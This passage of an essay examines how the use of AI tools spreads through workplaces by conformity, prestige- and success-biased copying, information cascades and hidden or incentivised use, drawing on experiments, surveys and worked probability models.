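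A mild tendency to copy the majority can even help people who gave up on something too early. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (2022) reports simulations and online experiments in which modest conformity improved a group's decisions by getting people to gather more information. Similarly, someone who abandoned a chatbot after two early errors might try it again because colleagues still use it.

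### Patterns that look like conformity

Outside the laboratory, researchers often have only records of how common a behaviour was and how many people took it up. An S-shaped relationship between the two can look like a sign of conformity even when there is none. Acerbi and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people under ten sets of rules, and two sets without any conformity produced this relationship.

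Under one rule, everyone copied at random from the same five people. Five people are more likely to agree with one another than a hundred are, so whatever was common in the population was often even more common among those five. Under the other rule, everyone preferred one of the two behaviours, copying it whenever they saw it and copying the alternative only some of the time. Both situations are easy to imagine in an office. Newcomers may learn mainly from a few senior analysts whose reports everyone reads, and skipping a check is attractive because it saves half an hour.

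In *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018) replied that an S-shaped curve, though a crude tool, still makes conformity highly probable. They showed that the curve in the preference simulation came partly from averaging over many separate runs. Acerbi's group accepted this in their *Reply to 'Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission'*, but pointed out that real experiments pool their results in the same way. This seems a serious problem for data on AI use, which usually pool many teams and firms.

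Acerbi and colleagues don't dispute that some laboratory experiments have shown true conformity, but they note that participants could see without effort exactly how many people had chosen each option, which rarely happens in ordinary life. In *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012) tested for conformity in a more natural setting. Visitors to a zoo exhibit could write or draw their answers to questions on cards, and the researchers varied how many of the cards already on display had writing or drawings. Visitors tended to do what they saw on the cards, but not disproportionately.

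### People who don't copy enough

In many experiments, people would have done better if they had paid more attention to others. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues reviewed five kinds of task in *Social information use and social information waste* (2021). They found 45 studies in which adults underused what they could learn from others and four in which they overused it. The review covers tasks in which researchers can determine the best use of the information, so it doesn't measure how much people copy in daily life.

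The clearest cases come from advice-taking experiments, in which someone estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate and then revises. If she has no reason to think that either of them knows more, she should move halfway, giving the other estimate a weight of 0.5. In all 40 such experiments for which Morin and colleagues list results, people gave the other person's estimate a weight below 0.5 in at least one condition. More recently, the average weight was 0.37 in *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty* (2025) and 0.34 in an experiment from *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex* (2025). At 0.34, a person who guesses 100 and sees an estimate of 200 revises to 134.

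Nobody has fully explained why people underuse information from others. Knowing the reasons for their own opinions can't be the only reason, because people also give too much weight to someone else's estimate when an experimenter tells them it is their own. Western individualism doesn't explain it either, since studies have found the same thing in Japan and China. Cruz y Celis Peniche (2026), in *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information*, tested whether people see information from others as riskier than what they learn themselves. In a farming game, 240 British adults learned how well two crops paid, either by trying them or by following other players, and then chose between growing one of the crops and taking a sure payment. Those who had learned from others were no more cautious than those who had tried the crops themselves.

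Other evidence suggests that people copy too much. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025), participants played a game that rewards being in the minority, and 30% of them followed the majority anyway. Telling them that the other players were bots made no difference. Cruz y Celis Peniche also contrasts the laboratory results with everyday life, where people seem to copy too much, as when they buy underwear because an athlete advertises it.

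The equal-weight standard also assumes the other person knows as much as the learner, so it doesn't apply to a colleague who has never opened a footnote.

### Following the crowd on AI

People may all use an AI tool because each of them found it useful, so a high rate of use doesn't show that they are copying the majority. Conformity alone can't explain how chatbots became common, because it would have discouraged people from using them while few others did. Something else must have led a majority to use them, at least within the teams where people saw one another's work. Conformity could then have helped to keep use high.

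A convincing test would vary how many colleagues a person sees skipping a check, while keeping fixed who those colleagues are, how good the AI's answers look and how long a check takes. People would be conforming if they skipped the check less than 20% of the time after seeing 20% of colleagues skip it, and more than 80% of the time after seeing 80% skip it. If their rate of skipping rose only from 35% to 65%, colleagues would still be influencing them, but less than if each person copied a colleague at random.

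The experiments on people in general suggest that a crowd mostly amplifies what its members were already inclined to do. Suppose each analyst, deciding alone, would skip the check 70% of the time because nothing has ever gone wrong. If analysts gave their colleagues' choices the same weight as the slot-machine players did (0.3), with the same exponent (3), the share skipping the check would settle at about 78%. The weight could well be higher in an office, because the players saw a payoff after every choice, while an analyst who pastes in a citation usually sees no result. At a weight of 0.6, the share skipping it would settle at about 88%.

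## Copying respected and successful people

The analyst probably doesn't give every colleague's habits the same weight. If one of the ten people she has watched is a partner whose advice everyone seeks, she may do as he does even if the other nine do the opposite. Prestige-biased copying means preferring to copy people others defer to. Success-biased copying, also called payoff-biased copying, means preferring to copy people whose visible results are good. Either can lead a newcomer to the best person to learn from, but only if deference and visible results reflect how well people do the job.

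### Deference as a clue to skill

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, explained prestige as an exchange. People give respect, favours and attention to those with skills worth copying, and in return get to stay close and learn from them. Prestige differs from dominance, in which people submit out of fear.

Deference then gives everyone else an easy way to guess who is skilled. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019), a review of the evidence, gives the example of people who hunt large, scattered animals. Luck affects each hunter's catch, so a newcomer might have to follow many hunts to find out who is best, but he can quickly see whom the others listen to. Deference is also harder to fake than confidence, because it comes from other people.

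Henrich and Gil-White also predicted that prestigious people would have influence outside their own field. It is hard to tell whether a good hunter succeeds because of his bow, his tracking or how well he sleeps, so a learner may do best to copy everything, including habits that don't help, like wearing a lucky charm. Similarly, an analyst who admires a partner for winning clients may copy both how he runs meetings and how he pastes in citations from a chatbot, even though the partner may have built his reputation before chatbots existed.

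There is little evidence that people copy respected people indiscriminately. Jiménez and Mesoudi found only one experiment that tested this. Young children saw bystanders watch one adult and ignore another. The children then tended to share the watched adult's preferences, but only for the kind of thing, food or artefacts, they had seen her express a preference about. Brand and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, studied established groups in Cornwall, such as chess and rowing clubs. When members nominated someone to answer bonus quiz questions for the group, they chose high scorers rather than the people they most respected.

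An office may be a harder case than a rowing club, because winning clients and writing reports look like parts of the same job. A partner's juniors may not see his use of AI as a separate skill at which he could be bad. (A manager's example can also influence staff through authority, which isn't the same as prestige.)

### When people fall back on prestige

Evidence on prestige within a single field is mixed too. In one experiment that Jiménez and Mesoudi review, adults designing virtual arrowheads copied the designs that other players had supposedly looked at longest. They used these viewing times, which the researchers had made up, about as much as scores. In another, attaching a famous name to a quotation didn't make people like it more. In *Prestige does not affect the cultural transmission of novel controversial arguments* (2020), Jiménez and Mesoudi themselves found no advantage for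 arguments from prestigious people.

In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) let prestige develop naturally during an online quiz. The 269 participants played in 30 groups of up to ten and could copy another player's answer to any of 100 questions. In 20 of the groups, anyone who chose to copy during the first 40 questions saw the other players' scores, so the most-copied players tended to be good at the quiz. In the ten control groups, copiers saw only random ID numbers, so how often they copied a player was unrelated to that player's skill.

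For the last 60 questions, copiers chose which information to see. When popularity reflected earlier scores, the typical player looked at popularity rather than ID numbers an estimated 96% of the time. When the scores were also available, players chose popularity only 3% of the time. People apparently used prestige as a substitute for information about success and mostly ignored it when they could see the scores.

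Whether people ignore meaningless prestige is less clear. Brand and colleagues report no strong evidence that the control groups preferred popularity to ID numbers, but their estimate is 83%, with a plausible range of 45% to 97%, so these players may well have preferred popularity. Better information also did not reliably raise scores, perhaps because players copied on only 9–15% of the later questions. They averaged about 70% with the better information and 67% without it.

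In *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people, in groups of ten, to judge whether a picture contained more blue dots or yellow ones. In each of 40 rounds, participants made their own judgement and then had to pick someone to copy. They saw how many times the group had copied each member so far. They also saw how often each member had been right in the last one, three, five or ten rounds, depending on the group.

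Participants who saw only one round of results gave prestige more than three times as much weight as accuracy. Those who saw ten rounds gave it less than half as much. People therefore relied on prestige most when it was the poorest guide to skill. In the groups with one round of results, several people with little skill became popular, while in the other groups, popular people had clearly been more accurate. Participants who saw one round may still have been right to rely on prestige, since a single result is also a very weak clue to skill.

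People were also more likely to copy someone whom others had already copied. The researchers estimated that a person who had been copied twice as often as another had almost seven times as much influence from prestige. ASU News' *From leadership to influencers* (2026) reports that one or two people ended up shaping most decisions in many groups. Because everyone had to copy someone in each round, the experiment measured whom people copy rather than how often they choose to copy.

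None of these experiments involved AI, so they can't show how strongly a respected colleague affects reliance on it. But an office where people rarely learn which citations were false resembles the groups that saw one round of results. Newcomers there can't easily see who uses the chatbot well, so they may copy respected colleagues instead. The people who first came to respect those colleagues may have known no more than the newcomers do about who uses it well.

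### Copying whoever seems to do better

Modellers often describe success-biased copying with the Fermi rule, which borrows its form from an equation in physics. A person with payoff *π*ᵢ compares herself with a random colleague whose payoff is *π*ₖ, and copies the colleague with probability

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*δ*(*π*ₖ − *π*ᵢ)))

The constant *δ* sets how strongly the difference in payoffs affects her choice. *P* is 50% if the payoffs are equal, rises towards 100% as the colleague's advantage grows, and falls towards 0% as the colleague does worse. Game theorists have also used this rule to model how AI users and developers respond to one another.

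People can compare only the results they see. Suppose each analyst writes one client report a week, and 5% of reports contain an error that wastes 40 hours. Skipping the citation check saves half an hour per report but loses an average of two hours to errors.

If colleagues see only who finishes first, skipping the check looks half an hour better. With payoffs in hours and *δ* = 2, when an analyst who checks compares herself with one who doesn't, she has a 73% chance of copying him. When he compares himself with her, he has a 27% chance of copying her. The table shows what happens if 10% of analysts skip the check at first and everyone makes one comparison a month.

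| Share of the losses that colleagues see | Apparent gain from skipping the check | Chance that a checker copies a skipper | Chance that a skipper copies a checker | Share skipping after ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 73% | 27% | 92% |
| A quarter | 0 minutes | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Half | −30 minutes | 27% | 73% | Under 1% |
| All | −90 minutes | 5% | 95% | Under 1% |

The habit of using AI without checking its output spreads whenever colleagues can trace less than a quarter of the losses to a skipped check. When errors surface late or never, colleagues may not trace any of the losses to one.

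The table is also optimistic, because it assumes that colleagues compare average losses. Most weeks have no loss, and a few have a very large one. Suppose everyone learned of every error at once but compared only the latest week's results. Skipping the check would look half an hour better in 95% of comparisons and 39.5 hours worse in the rest. Skipping would still spread, because under the Fermi rule a loss of three hours already brings the chance of copying close to zero, and a loss of 40 hours can't lower it much further. Colleagues would have to compare at least eight weeks of results at a time for checking to spread instead.

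Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath described a similar process in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016). In their model, labs that put less effort into rigour publish more papers, and more of their findings are false. Labs that publish a lot produce more new labs, which inherit their methods, so poor methods spread even though nobody sets out to cheat. When labs in the model repeated one another's studies, the decline in rigour slowed but didn't stop. Like finishing times in the analyst's office, publication counts are easy to see but don't reflect errors.

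### More code and finished software

In software development, early signs of success with AI can differ greatly from the final results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and software releases rose by only 30%.

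The gap is slightly smaller than it looks from these figures. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan article, that the researchers didn't estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, because those agents can't release software directly. With those agents excluded, commits rose by 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30% rise in releases.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. Either many of the extra apps weren't very good, or people hadn't found them yet.

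A programmer who judged a colleague's AI use by counting commits would think it had more than doubled the colleague's output, but would see a much smaller gain by counting releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. Their study shows that visible activity can exaggerate the benefits of AI, but it doesn't show that AI does hidden harm.

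*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for such harm among 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that become part of the product) per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 early in 2025. AI use explains at least a 1.5-fold increase, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rest it caused. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones didn't rise.

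This is evidence against large hidden losses, at least in the short run. A programmer at this company who copied the heaviest AI users may have made a good choice. But the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews, which rose from about 19% to 84%, may have made up for some of this.

Somebody has to notice a fault before reversing a change, so a steady rate of reversals is less reassuring when fewer people read the code. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company's official measure of success also counted merged changes, but not how carefully anyone had reviewed them. Neither study tested whether programmers copied one another, but anyone at this company who used the official measure to decide whom to copy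 would have seen the extra output without seeing that review had become less thorough.

### When groups compete

Copying successful people can hold a group back even when everyone sees results accurately. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) simulated two ways of using AI in creative work. Some agents used AI as a complement, taking suggestions but producing most of the work themselves. Others used it as a substitute and let it produce most of the work.

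In each round, agents try to learn from the most skilled agent they can find. Most fall short, but a few surpass the agent they copied, and agents in the next round learn from those few. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces the average shortfall but also makes results more alike, and that both effects are stronger with substitution. Each agent then compares skills with another agent and uses the Fermi rule to decide whether to copy that agent's way of using AI.

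The formula for the learning step shows why this can go wrong. Let *α* be the typical shortfall and *β* the spread of results. On average, a learner ends up *α* − 0.58*β* below the person she copied, while the best of *N* learners ends up *β*(0.58 + ln *N*) − *α* above that person. The table uses a group of 1,000 and illustrative values of *α* = 7 and *β* = 1 for learning without AI. In one of the paper's examples, complementary use reduces *α* by 20% and *β* by 5%, and substitution halves both.

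| Way of using AI | Average learner's skill, compared with the person copied | Best learner's skill, compared with the person copied |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.4 | +0.5 |
| Complement | −5.1 | +1.5 |
| Substitute | −3.2 | +0.2 |

Substitution gives the average person the best result, so others copy it. But the group's progress depends on its best learners, and they improve much faster with complementary use. In the paper's simulation of this example, populations that adopted substitution did better at first, but those that adopted complementary use overtook them after 18 rounds. When both kinds of user mixed freely in one population, substitution took over.

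Competition between groups could reverse this result. Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 agents into three groups. One started without AI, another with 10% of its members using AI as a complement, and the third with 10% using it as a substitute. In one simulation, agents made 85% of their comparisons within their own group, and complementary use became the most common strategy overall. Limited contact between groups kept substitution out long enough for the group with complementary users to outperform the others, and agents elsewhere then copied them. In a wider set of simulations with different settings, complementary use spread only when agents made more than about 90% of their comparisons within their own group.

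Zhong and colleagues say that their model lacks strong empirical validation. It also doesn't cover hidden errors, because its agents see one another's skill accurately and the harm comes from a loss of variety. Still, competition between groups might help with hidden errors too. The analyst's firm loses 40 hours to a false citation even if nobody can trace the loss to a person. Firms that check should therefore do better over time, and others might copy them if they can work out why.

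But analysts change jobs and read online about how people at other firms use AI, so the boundaries between firms aren't that strong. A habit that saves half an hour a week could spread across the industry before any firm had lost enough clients to show that it was a mistake. Stronger boundaries would slow the spread of such habits, but also of better ways to check.

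## Judging an AI system by how many people use it

Without setting out to copy anyone, the analyst may notice that most of the firm uses the chatbot and conclude that it must be reliable, because so many people probably wouldn't keep using a bad one. She is treating her colleagues' choices as evidence about the chatbot, so this isn't conformist transmission. The inference works if those colleagues relied on evidence of their own. Two models from 1992 show how it can fail if they drew the same inference from earlier users.

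### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person sees what earlier people chose but not why. In an AI version of the model, colleagues decide in turn whether to use a new tool that is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Each tries it privately, and the trial gives the right impression 70% of the time. They want to use the tool only if it is reliable, and they toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

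Ann goes first and has only her own trial to go on, so her choice reveals how it went. If she uses the tool and Bob's trial also goes well, he uses it too. If his trial goes badly, the two trials cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Carol sees Ann and Bob using the tool, but her own trial went badly. She can work out how likely all this would be in each case:

Reliable tool: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 2) × 0.3 ≈ 0.179

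Unreliable tool: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 2) × 0.7 ≈ 0.137

In each line, the first number is the chance that Ann uses the tool, the term in brackets is the chance that Bob then uses it too, and the last number is the chance that Carol's trial goes badly. The probability that the tool is reliable is 0.179 ÷ (0.179 + 0.137), or 57%, so Carol should use it despite her bad trial.

Carol would also have used the system after a good trial, so the next person, Dan, learns nothing new from her choice. He faces the same decision as Carol, and so does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, a sequence of choices in which people reasonably follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later people can't learn from that evidence. A cascade of refusals starts in the same way if Ann and Bob both refuse. If they make different choices, Carol knows that their trials had opposite results,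 and she relies on her own trial, as Ann did.

To find out how often a cascade goes wrong, suppose the tool is reliable. Ann and Bob both use it with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5%, and both refuse it with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5%. The other 21% of the time they split, and the process starts again with the same odds. The group therefore ends up using the tool with probability 59.5 ÷ (59.5 + 19.5), or 75.3%, and wrongly refuses it 24.7% of the time. The figures are the same for wrongly using an unreliable tool. If *p* is the accuracy of each trial, the general formula is

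*P*(right cascade) = *p*(*p* + 1) ÷ [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

Cascades also start quickly. The chance that ten people go by without one is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%.

| Accuracy of each private trial | One person alone is wrong | The cascade is wrong | The majority of 11 shared trials is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | Under 0.1% |

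If each trial is 70% accurate, seeing what hundreds of colleagues chose lowers the analyst's risk of error from 30% to 25%, while hearing how 11 of their trials went would lower it to 8%. The analyst would learn more by briefly asking a few colleagues what the chatbot got wrong than by counting everyone who uses it.

Abhijit Banerjee independently reached a similar result in 1992, with a model in which people choose from a continuous range of options and only one is right. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that each person in his model has either no evidence or a single tip. The tip is either exactly right or worthless, and the person can't tell which. An option someone has already picked may be right, while one just beside it almost certainly isn't, so later people may all settle on an early mistake. Banerjee's model is more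 like picking one AI tool out of dozens than deciding whether to use a particular one.

Cascades depend on choices being coarse. If people can make small adjustments to a choice to reflect their evidence, those who choose later can keep learning from what they see. The analyst could express a slight doubt about the chatbot by checking three of the eleven citations instead of none. But if her colleagues see only that she uses it, they won't learn about her doubt.

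### What a little public evidence can do

Once a cascade has started, further users add no evidence. Even if a thousand people in a row use the tool, their choices justify only about 75% confidence in it, because everyone from Carol onward would have used it whatever their own trials had shown.

One public test can therefore break the cascade, even if it is no more accurate than a single person's trial. If the test goes badly, confidence in the tool drops from 75% to 57%. The next person then follows the result of her own trial, so her choice again reveals that result to others. The group now has a 62% chance of ending up in a cascade of refusals if the tool is unreliable, and an 11% chance if the tool is reliable and the test was mistaken.

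A few public tests can make a group more likely to end up in the right cascade. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, private signals are right 75% of the time, and by the 1,000th person the group is in the right cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if an average of one public signal appears along the way, and to 98% with ten.

However, the same kind of information can do harm if it comes too early. Suppose reviewers publish a test of a new tool before anyone in the office has tried it, and the test has a 71% chance of being right. Ann should follow the test even if her own trial gives the opposite result, and so should everyone else. The office then makes the right choice 71% of the time, compared with 75% without the published test. A slightly better-informed senior colleague has the same effect by choosing first. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the ancient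 Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from simply following senior ones.

People may also abandon a cascade because they suspect conditions have changed. In one of the review's examples, there is a 5% chance that the better choice has switched, but the group reverses its behaviour more than 9% of the time. A new version of a chatbot could lead its users to reconsider even if it was no better or worse than the old one.

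The 1992 paper offers hybrid corn as a real example of a wrong cascade that corrected itself. In a New Mexico village of 84 growers, the share planting a new hybrid rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old corn, but the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. They may equally have been learning from their own experience rather than from each other, since the yield was obvious at harvest and the taste became clear only when they ate the corn.

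Some widespread habits are less fragile. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) predicts that early patterns of AI use will become harder to change as people form habits and organisations build their processes around them. It compares this to the QWERTY keyboard, which people still use although more efficient layouts exist. An office that has reorganised its work around a chatbot would probably keep it after one bad test, even if staff first adopted it because of a cascade, while a firm that merely tolerates the chatbot might drop it.

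### Cascades in the laboratory

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997), each participant saw a private draw from one of two urns. Participants then took turns announcing which urn they thought the draws came from, and earned money if they were right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses gave later participants good reason to ignore their own draws.

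People follow others less readily than the theory predicts, though. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 such experiments and estimated when participants would have earned more by following others. In those situations, most still followed their own evidence. The average participant went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1, although any odds above 1 to 1 would have justified doing so. An earlier version of the analysis found that participants earned 53% of the possible payoff in these situations, only slightly more than they would have by choosing at random.

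The cost of this reluctance now looks smaller. In a comment on the paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) pointed out that Weizsäcker had judged choices partly by the draws that happened to come up in the data, whereas participants knew the true probabilities and could only be expected to use those. They applied the true probabilities to a slightly different set of 30,683 decisions and found that participants followed others 60% of the time when that was the better choice, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%, and earned 87% of what they could have. When their own evidence was the better guide, participants chose correctly 92% of the time and earned 93% of what they could have. People do follow others too little, but most of their mistakes cost them little because the two options are nearly equally good.

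These results suggest that Carol might not join the cascade. Her bad trial has a 57% chance of being misleading, and even by the more generous estimate, the average participant needed about 61% to go against their own evidence. But if Bob also favours his own evidence instead of tossing a coin, Carol can infer that both earlier users had good trials. The chance that her own trial is misleading then rises to 70%, and she would probably follow them. If everyone broke ties like this, only about 16% of cascades would be wrong instead of 25%. A person who is too attached to her own evidence can help those who come after her, because her choice shows what that evidence was.

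Eyster and Rabin's *Rational and Naive Herding* describes a mistake with the opposite effect. In their model, people assume that everyone before them chose using only their own private evidence. They don't realise that most of those people were also following others, so they count the evidence of the first few people repeatedly. They can become completely confident in a wrong choice, and may do worse on average than if they had seen nobody else's choices.

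The laboratory results don't rule this out, because someone can give each choice too little weight and still become overconfident after seeing enough of them. Suppose the analyst lets each user of the chatbot raise the odds that it is reliable by only 10%. After 50 users, she would put the odds at 117 to 1, although a cascade justifies only about 3 to 1. A group that reasons like this would not be fragile, because one bad public test should lower their odds by a factor of 2.3, which would still leave them at about 50 to 1.

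The participants also had better evidence than office workers do. They knew exactly how accurate each draw was, and the draws were independent. Colleagues who try a chatbot may all ask it easy questions or all miss the same invented citations. If most trials of an unreliable tool seem to go well, sharing the results only spreads the mistake, and most users can be wrong even without a cascade.

### What colleagues can see

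The analyst also has to know who uses the chatbot, and she is more likely to notice people who use it than people who tried it and gave up. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck tested a similar situation in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*. Participants chose in turn whether to invest, and saw how many people before them had invested but not how many had declined. They didn't know their own place in the sequence, so a low number could mean that many had declined or that few had yet decided. In theory, only cascades of investing should have formed, but cascades of not investing formed too, and cascades of investing were rarer than predicted.

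Users may also have reasons to hide their use of AI. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 people and found that those who use AI at work expect and receive harsher judgements from others. A poster on the research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), reports that people rated employees who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got other help or none. In a hiring task with real incentives, people who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire those who did. This gives staff a particular reason to hide their AI use from colleagues who don't use AI and so have the least experience of their own to judge it by.

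The penalty may depend on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which people were criticized far less for using AI on practical tasks, such as writing code, than on social ones. But in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers identical code, and those who believed that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

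The University of Melbourne and KPMG ran the largest survey of concealment, questioning people in 47 countries for a 2025 report. The figure Euronews reported, that 57% of employees had hidden their use of AI, comes from this survey. In the same survey, 66% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. If both figures describe the same employees, at least 23% had done both. The newer American polls mentioned earlier give lower figures for both habits, but their questions and respondents were different.

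Surveys may miss some hidden use. For *Underreporting of AI use*, presented in 2026, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas surveyed 338 students at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI, but the students put the figure for their peers at 90%. The researchers concluded that students were underreporting their own use because they were ashamed of it. In a follow-up survey of 98 undergraduates, some said admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work.

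The Hechinger Report says the researchers also considered another explanation for the gap, that students might overestimate their peers' use because they see chatbots open on laptops and hear people talk about them. It also describes the 90% as the share of respondents who believed that the average student uses AI. If that was the question, the two figures may not conflict, because when 60% of students use AI, the typical student is a user and every respondent could truthfully say so.

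In a survey at a liberal arts college, *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found almost no gap between students' reported AI use and their guesses about their peers. Students guessed on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, and 62% said they used it at least occasionally during the semester. Groups that used AI more also guessed higher, perhaps because students judge from the people around them. Students at this college may have been more honest about their own use, or they may have underestimated both their own use and their peers'.

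There is stronger evidence that people underreport AI use they know is forbidden. The Cheat Sheet's newsletter article *Research: AI Cheating is Nearly 3x What Students Admit* describes a study in which 9.6% of students admitted to cheating with ChatGPT when asked directly, while a list experiment produced an estimate of 23.7%. In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list apply to them but not which ones, and only some people's lists include the sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people the sensitive statement applies to.

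People hide their AI use from some people more than others. In interviews for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), most of the 19 computing students said they hid their use from classmates and instructors, for example by closing tabs or dimming their screens. Eight said they were comfortable telling people in some settings, such as among close friends or where others were already using AI openly. A professor and a student in the same class could therefore form different ideas of how common AI use is, and neither would be seeing a random sample.

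### Use for show

Some companies have given staff an incentive to use more AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) quotes a Fortune report about a dashboard at Meta that ranked employees by how many tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) they used. Over 30 days, the total exceeded 60 trillion tokens, and the top-ranked user averaged 281 billion. At $5 per million tokens, that user's tokens would have cost over $1.4 million.

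A token total like this is weak evidence of how many people find AI useful, because about 214 people using it as much as the top user could account for all 60 trillion tokens. Employees who want to climb the ranking can also run AI on tasks that don't need it, so their use is partly a response to the ranking rather than a sign of what they think of the tool.

Some people adopt AI because they fear falling behind, even when no company ranks them. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) studied parents' demand for AI tools for their teenagers' education, and argue that this fear can lead people to embrace technologies whose consequences are uncertain. When parents buy a tool for this reason, the increase in users is not evidence that it works.

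### Which way the count misleads

The earlier example, in which trials are right 70% of the time, can show how these distortions affect an observer. If colleagues decide independently, each one who uses the tool multiplies the observer's odds that it is reliable by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, and each one who doesn't use it divides the odds by the same amount.

If half of the users hide their use, each visible user is still as strong evidence for the tool as before, because visible users still had good trials. But each person who appears not to use the tool is weaker evidence against it, because some of these people are hidden users. If instead half of the staff use the tool because of a company ranking, whatever they think of it, each user is weaker evidence for it. Anyone who refuses despite the ranking is still as strong evidence against it as before.

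| What the observer sees | Open and free choice | Half of users hide | Half of staff use it for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague who uses the tool | 2.3 to 1 for | 2.3 to 1 for | 1.3 to 1 for |
| A colleague who seems not to use it | 2.3 to 1 against | 1.3 to 1 against | 2.3 to 1 against |

These differences add up quickly. If the analyst sees four users and six apparent non-users and takes this at face value, the odds are 5.4 to 1 that the tool is unreliable. If she knows that half of the users hide, the odds are 5.9 to 1 that it is reliable. With a ranking, the error runs the other way. Six users and four refusals seem to give odds of 5.4 to 1 that the tool is reliable, when the correct odds are 5.9 to 1 that it is unreliable.

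Concealment therefore makes a tool look less reliable than it is, and rankings make it look more reliable, unless observers correct for them. If observers overcorrect, the errors reverse. A student who assumes that 90% of her classmates secretly use AI, when only 60% do, will overrate the evidence in its favour. Both distortions could exist in one firm, where staff run up token counts for the dashboard and remove any sign of AI from reports to clients. They would not necessarily cancel out, because programmers might see mostly the inflated token counts and consultants mostly the reports with no sign of AI.

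Hidden use can also make AI look worse by concealing its successes. If an analyst secretly uses a chatbot to write an excellent report, her colleagues credit her, but they blame the chatbot if they find an invented citation with a ChatGPT tag in the web address. An observer who learns about AI use mainly from such discoveries will greatly overestimate how often it fails. But when an analyst finds an invented citation in her own draft and fixes it without telling anyone, the chatbot looks better than it is. Which effect is larger depends on whether people find most errors before or after a report leaves the office.

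An analyst can learn even less from the number of users about whether they check the chatbot's answers. Colleagues who hide their use must also hide their checks, and a token count is the same whether or not anyone read the output.

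## Evidence that AI use spreads from person to person

Suppose the analyst's team uses the chatbot far more than the team down the corridor. Her teammates may have picked up the habit from one another, but they also do the same kind of work, have the same manager and attended the same training session. The firm may even have put people who like new software on the same team, which would be an example of homophily, the tendency of similar people to end up together. Any of these could give people similar habits without imitation.

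Shared work can make AI use look imitated when it isn't. In a hypothetical firm, a chatbot suits the work of half the teams, and 60% of the people on those teams start using it. It suits the other teams less well, and only 20% of their members start using it. Everyone decides independently, without copying anyone else. The odds that a person uses the chatbot are 1.5 to 1 on the first group of teams and 0.25 to 1 on the second. A researcher who compared people with many AI-using teammates to people with few would find a sixfold difference in odds, and could easily mistake it for the effect of imitation.

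*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which uses a 2024 survey of European workers, found that people were much more likely to use generative AI at work if it could do more of the tasks in their occupation. This held after controlling for workers' skills, computer use and industry.

### What an adoption curve can show

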